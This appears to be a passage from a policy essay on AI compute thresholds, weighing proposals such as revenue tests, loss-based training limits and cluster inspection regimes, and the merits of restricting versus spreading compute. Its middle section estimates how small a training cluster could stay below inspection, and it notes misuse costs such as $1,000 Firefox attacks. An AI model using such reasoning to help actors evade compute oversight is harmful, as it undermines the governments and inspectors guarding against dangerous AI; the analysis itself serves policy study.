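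In October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Many start-ups will probably pass 10^25 FLOP as chips get cheaper. But if the bill includes the revenue and spending tests from Anthropic's June proposal, most of them would still be exempt.

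Those tests make sense if the worst dangers appear first at the richest companies, but they work badly for an ability that has already spread, because a small developer with a dangerous model would have no obligations. Some dangerous models may never need much compute. Pilz and colleagues note that the first version of AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of even the lower threshold, and that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

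OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, according to Kaplan. Labs would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Such a limit wouldn't go out of date as training became more efficient, because it would apply however little compute a model used. But because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, labs would also need to test what the finished models can do.

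### Clusters too small to notice

Some proposals for an international agreement rely on inspectors watching every large cluster, and backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines these proposals. One of them, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, unwatched clusters may soon be big enough to use those algorithms dangerously.

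Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's better methods cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

That is a fairly big project to hide. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would take about 8,000 of them a full year, and they would draw around 10 megawatts. But if methods improve tenfold in a year, 800 chips and one megawatt would then be enough. That is close to the 760 H100s at which the new American rule on overseas data centers begins to apply. Nesov is probably right about today, but backslashN could be right within a year or two.

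Once a developer has released a dangerous model's weights, none of this matters to someone who only wants to use the model. At $2 per GPU-hour, the $1,000 spent on each Firefox attack would rent eight H100s for less than three days, which is too little for any plausible inspection system to detect.

### What this means for restricting and spreading compute

Even if a government holds a rival to a tenth of the leader's compute, the rival gets each new ability within a year or two, or sooner if it can download a model that has it. Whether the delay justifies the restriction depends on what people do with the time. In cybersecurity, they can repair software. For a weapon that people can't defend against, the delay helps mainly if governments use it to control the other things an attacker needs.

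Restrictions on compute stay effective longer when the aim is to stay ahead of a rival or to have more AI labor, because better algorithms help both sides and leave the ratio of their compute unchanged. The government still has to keep enforcing the limits as new chips come out.

The need for many chips also gives governments a way to stop some kinds of misuse. Pilz and colleagues recall that Amazon's cloud business cut off the social network Parler after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A cloud company could similarly cut off someone renting enough chips to run a scam with a hundred thousand copies of a model, but someone who needs one copy for a weekend is much harder to find.

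A government can also slow the growth of AI capabilities without reducing the amount of work AI does. Under Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute, a company would improve its models more slowly but could use the freed chips to do more work with its existing models.

Spreading compute across many groups lets more of them train capable models, but they won't catch the leading labs. Suppose a government can pay for 10^26 FLOP of training a year. If it gives ten universities 10^25 FLOP each, all ten can train models with abilities that take 10^25 FLOP, but none can reach an ability that takes 10^26. Pilz and colleagues expect academics and individuals to have a wider range of interests than companies do, so the universities would probably find more uses for AI than a single large project would. A government that wants a public competitor to the leading labs has to concentrate its chips, which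 gives up much of the benefit of spreading them.

Wider access also helps people who want to do harm, but mostly by giving them abilities they could soon get by downloading a model. It may help defenders more, because many of the people who maintain widely used software are volunteers with no budget for AI. Finding unknown flaws probably costs more than the $1,000 it took to exploit a published fix, but even at $10,000 a project, $50 million would pay for a thorough search of 5,000 projects.
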